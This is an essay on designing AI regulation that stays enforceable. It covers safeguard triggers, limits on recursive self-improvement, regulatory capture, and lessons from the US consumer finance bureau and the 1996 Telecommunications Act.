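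Suppose a law requires strict safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. Without the model, 20% of novices succeed. With it, 35% do, so the safeguards are not required. If the novices first get a week's training in using the model, 45% succeed, and the safeguards are required. Both tests are reasonable, so a company that designs the test can, without falsifying anything, decide whether it must adopt the safeguards.

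The AI Act gives the developer less control over its main trigger. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach the computing threshold. The company can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so delay doesn't help the company. The Commission can also act on a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

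Companies have begun to propose triggers for slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt "common limits" and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would rest partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. The limits would also be voluntary, and each developer would judge its own progress.

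In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wants evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees. The two proposals depend on each other, because outsiders can hardly tell how much of a company's research its AI is doing unless they can see the work.

A report that Governor Newsom commissioned recommends that the state of California set safety standards, cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

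A government may refuse to make the finding that would trigger a stricter rule. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit a pollutant from new cars once the agency's head judges that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. Campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases in 1999. The agency refused in 2003, the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in 2007, and it made the finding only in 2009. In 2025, under another president, it proposed to withdraw the finding.

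Legislators can reduce this danger by specifying what happens when officials do nothing. An AI law could require a decision within 60 days of a warning from independent evaluators and treat silence as a finding that the trigger has been met. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best access to the evidence. Some false alarms would then delay harmless models, so the first duty to take effect should be one a company can easily reverse, such as pausing release while outsiders repeat the test.

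## Which institutions and market rules keep reform possible?

Most of these clauses depend on officials who are able and willing to use them. An agency with the power to lower a computing threshold won't lower it if its director dislikes regulation, or if nobody tells the agency that smaller models have become dangerous. Callander proposes two remedies that address the conditions around a law more than its text. The first is to shield policymaking from the industry's market power, and the second is to shape the market so that companies gain less political power from it.

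### Callander's two remedies

A legislature can shield AI regulation from industry influence by handing it to an independent agency while the industry is still weak. Companies influence elected officials by delivering votes, which are of little use to regulators who never run for office. Congress could still overrule the agency, but the industry would usually need 60 senators to pass a law weakening it, compared with only 41 to block a new law.

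Callander suggests a new agency devoted to AI, which he thinks companies would be less likely to capture. A more modest option is to make one existing agency clearly responsible for AI. US agencies often have overlapping powers, so companies and campaigners can look for the friendliest one. The choice of agency also affects whether lawyers, economists or engineers interpret the law.

Callander's other remedy would let AI companies grow rich but keep money, jobs and a sympathetic public message in different firms. The companies that develop models have most of the money. Companies that build applications on those models, such as a tutoring service or a tool for doctors, may come to have more employees and a more appealing message. If the law kept the two kinds of company apart, no single firm would have all three sources of political strength. Callander hopes they would then compete in politics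 too, and tell officials more about the technology as they lobbied. He offers this only as a sketch and doesn't name an industry where it has worked.

### What happened to the US consumer finance regulator

Callander's example of a dedicated agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, after the financial crisis, to oversee mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. He asks how different the industry would look if the bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. The record of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provides a partial answer. It had the power to ban unfair mortgage practices from 1994, but it had other priorities and issued broad rules only in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. This supports creating a dedicated agency, though a president who wanted light rules could have appointed a passive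 director there too.

Congress gave the bureau unusual protection. Its director requests money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, instead of asking Congress for it each year (Goodwin, *Court rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel funding theory*, 2026). The president could originally dismiss the director only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020.

In 2025 the Trump administration began to shrink the bureau. It told staff to stop work, closed examinations and ended contracts and enforcement cases, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. It also tried to dismiss up to 90% of the bureau's employees, but a judge stopped the dismissals in March. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not legally request money because the Federal Reserve was making a loss and so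 had no "combined earnings". A judge ruled in December that the phrase meant everything the Federal Reserve earns. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, requested the money the next month, as American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026) reported.

In June 2026 an appeals court also blocked a revised plan to cut about two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026)). The bureau and its staff union then agreed to pause layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. In September a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to advance the nominee, Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One, over Democrats' objections that he was too close to the industry (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)).

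The bureau has survived but does much less. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a follow-up published on 1 December 2026, found that 679 employees, almost 40% of the staff, had left by July through retirement or voluntary departures. The bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The bureau says it is reducing regulatory burden and respecting the limits of its authority.

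### What independence protects against

Separate funding protected the bureau from annual budget fights and, with the help of judges, from a president who wanted to cut off its money. But in 2025, the same tax and spending law that set the earnings test for colleges reduced the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill by a simple majority, so the 60-vote barrier that Callander relies on did not apply. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026), the cut will probably constrain the bureau whatever the courts decide about its staff.

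Independence also did not protect the bureau from its own leaders. In July 2026 Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" (Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*). Judges could order him to request money, but they could hardly make him investigate banks vigorously. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving an agency duties that a court can check, such as inspecting every frontier developer once a year and publishing the results by a set date. But officials would then have less freedom to move staff to a more urgent danger.

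No legal form fully protects a regulator, since even constitutional status did not save Mexico's telecoms regulator from a later majority. It helps to have a second regulator that can act if the first pulls back. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reports that several US states expanded their own enforcement as the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew. They could do so because federal law had left them their powers.

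### How a new regulator could be captured

Besides a hostile president, a new agency risks capture by the companies it regulates. In *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Smakman (2024) used case studies, interviews and workshops with experts to examine how the United Kingdom regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. Some critics of financial regulation told them that small, specialised regulators are more vulnerable to capture, which casts doubt on Callander's preference for a new agency. An AI agency would deal with the same few companies every week, and those companies could offer its best staff far higher salaries.

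The way companies fund their regulator can also affect their influence over it. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, gets most of its money from industry, and some interviewees thought that fees gave companies leverage over regulators. An agency that earns a fee for each application has a reason to keep applicants happy. A levy that every large developer must pay, whatever the agency decides, would give each company less influence.

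Governments often ask regulators to promote growth as well as safety. Davies and Smakman think this can compromise safety without much benefit to the public. They cite research finding that about two-thirds of medicines given faster review did no better than existing alternatives. That is weak evidence about growth targets, because regulators also speed up reviews to help very sick patients. But the two aims do conflict, which matters for the three AI bills in Congress. The bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

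A second institution can limit the damage from regulatory capture. The MHRA decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the UK, and another body, NICE, decides whether the health service should pay for it, so a company that wins over one still has to convince the other. An AI regulator and a separate government purchasing body could check each other similarly, though two reviews take longer and the bodies may disagree.

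### Why regulators need their own data

Officials who propose a stricter rule usually have to justify it, while a company that wants no change can say that nobody has proved the harm. The US Education Department lost its 2011 college rule because it could not justify one number in it. Davies and Smakman find that gathering evidence often requires regulation first. If a government waits for evidence before it imposes any duties, the evidence may therefore go uncollected.

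Voluntary reporting is a poor substitute. Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that around 90% of harmful drug reactions in the UK go unreported. Suppose a medicine injures 10,000 people one year and doctors report a tenth of the cases. The next year it injures 20,000, but doctors are busier and report a twentieth. The regulator receives 1,000 reports in both years, so it can't tell from them that injuries have doubled.

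Compulsory duties can also fail once a company has permission to sell. Companies missed the deadline for 47% of the follow-up studies that the European regulator required for cancer medicines. A regulator therefore needs several sources of information that do not all depend on the company's cooperation.

| Duty | What the regulator learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and usage | How often harm occurs, and whether it is becoming more common | The company may decide what counts as an incident |
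| Outside audits | Whether tests and safeguards work as the company claims | Auditors may see only what the company shows them, and want to be hired again |
| Whistleblower protection | What the company knew but left out | It depends on an employee taking a risk |

Regulators need usage figures to interpret reports of harm, because 300 reports about a model with a million users indicate a much higher rate of reported harm than 300 about a model with a billion. A regulator that collects these figures from the beginning can also compare the years before and after a new rule and use the comparison to defend the rule in court. The regulator or an independent body should choose the measurements, as Davies and Smakman recommend.

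The costs of these duties fall hardest on small firms. Davies and Smakman describe how small drug developers often sell their discoveries, or themselves, to large companies that can afford clinical trials. Compulsory audits could likewise push AI start-ups to sell to incumbents, which would make the incumbents stronger. Basic incident reports are cheap enough to require from almost all developers, while a law could limit full audits to the largest developers and the most dangerous models.

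A government can ignore a regulator even when the regulator has good data. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 deals with this by requiring an independent committee to report every year on whether the government is meeting its emissions targets. The Act sets no penalty for failure, but citizens can sue over inadequate plans, and such cases have sometimes forced the government to revise its strategy. By contrast, when American states tried to enforce the college rule, the courts would not hear the case. An AI law could follow the British model by requiring the government to answer a yearly independent report and letting outsiders sue if it does not.

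### The 1996 Telecommunications Act

Data will not help much if customers must use the incumbent. In the United States in the 1990s, local telephone companies controlled the wires into most homes, and rivals needed those wires to reach customers. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) calls such a facility a chokepoint and reviews how Congress tried to open the wires to rivals.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to connect their rivals' calls, rent parts of their networks to those rivals, and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. It also gave the largest local companies a reason to cooperate, because they could sell long-distance service to their local customers only after opening their networks. The Federal Communications Commission conducted more than 100 rulemakings and other proceedings to implement the Act.

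The incumbents spent years in court disputing what they had to rent out and at what price. In 2004 a federal court struck down important parts of the rental rules. AT&T and MCI, which had both relied on renting lines, then sold themselves to two of the large local companies. The government had separated AT&T from its local telephone companies in the 1980s, but mergers have since reunited much of the old company, an outcome Brookings summarizes as "Scale won". The rule letting customers keep their numbers when they switched companies survived, however, and expanded to mobile phones in 2003.

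Number portability may have lasted because it needs little attention from a regulator once the technical system works, whereas access rules need constant attention, as in Mexico. Cable and mobile companies also built their own networks, so competition did not depend entirely on the access rules, and the mergers did less harm than they would have done in 1996.

Access duties can also discourage risky investments, such as building a network or training a frontier model. Suppose a new network costs $100 million and has an equal chance of earning $250 million or nothing. The company expects to earn $125 million on average, so it builds. If rivals can rent a successful network at prices that bring in only the $100 million it cost, the company expects to earn $50 million on average and does not build. A fair rental price has to cover the risk of failure too, which makes it hard to calculate and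 easy to attack as too high.

### Access and separation in AI

Brookings sees possible chokepoints in AI chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It proposes that the companies controlling them offer access on fair and equal terms, subject to safety and national security, and argues that safety oversight is impossible until they do. The claim about oversight goes too far, because a government evaluator can inspect a closed model even if competitors have no right to use it. Equal access and safety can even conflict. A developer needs to be able to refuse a customer who may be planning a cyberattack, but it could use that risk as an excuse to refuse a rival.

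Separating model developers from application companies would remove the developer's reason to favour its own products, but it would also lose some benefits. Brookings acknowledges that combining the two can improve efficiency, performance and safety. For example, a developer that runs its own chatbot sees directly how people misuse the model, while one that only supplies other companies would have to rely on them to report it.

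Separation would also come late, since OpenAI already owns ChatGPT and Google has built its Gemini models into Gmail. It would now mean breaking up popular products. It would also have to cover exclusive supply deals and other ties that can survive a change of owner, as Estonia's franchise contracts showed.

The political benefit would depend on the rule under debate. Application companies would support a law that gave them cheaper access to models, and developers would oppose it. But a safety rule that made models more expensive would hurt both, and they might fight it together. Much of the opposition to Colorado's AI Act came from businesses that used AI.

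### Creating alternatives and allies

A regulator can threaten an incumbent more credibly if the incumbent's customers can switch to a competitor. India's Supreme Court could cancel mobile licences partly because customers could take their numbers to another operator. An AI law could require chatbot providers to let users export their conversations, instructions and files in a common format. Government contracts could require an agency to test a second supplier's model regularly, so that the agency could switch to it if a regulator suspended the first supplier's model.

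These rules can make switching between AI models cheaper but not free, and it will never be as simple as moving a phone number. A business that has trained a model on its own data can take the data elsewhere but must repeat the training. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money, and exported conversations can expose private information if they reach the wrong person.

A strict rule also needs someone to defend it after the public loses interest. The lawsuits that kept the US consumer bureau operating came from its staff union and non-profit groups that depend on its work, not from the millions of borrowers it protects. Without an organised group that had the right to sue, the bureau's legal protections might have achieved very little.

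Legislators can help organise the scattered people who would benefit from reform. In British finance, certain consumer bodies can bring a "super-complaint" on behalf of everyone affected by a problem, and a permanent consumer panel advises the regulator. Davies and Smakman found some optimism about such arrangements, but interviewees still thought private companies had too much influence. Some AI campaigners worry mainly about discrimination and others about catastrophe. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* suggests both groups could support more technical expertise in government, since neither can get its rules enforced without it.

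A law can also give businesses a reason to support it. Hungarian pharmacists who had bought a quarter of their pharmacy stood to gain from the next stage of the reform. In AI, companies that build applications would defend a right of access to models, and auditors would defend compulsory audits. But auditors would earn their fees whether or not the audits found anything, so they might defend a useless procedure as firmly as a good one.

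If a law made developers liable for serious harm and required them to insure against it, insurers would lose money whenever a model caused damage. They would therefore want good incident data and strict tests, and could afford to lobby for them. This would work for frequent, moderate harms, which insurers can price. For a catastrophe larger than any insurer could pay for, the government would have to cover the losses and make developers take precautions.
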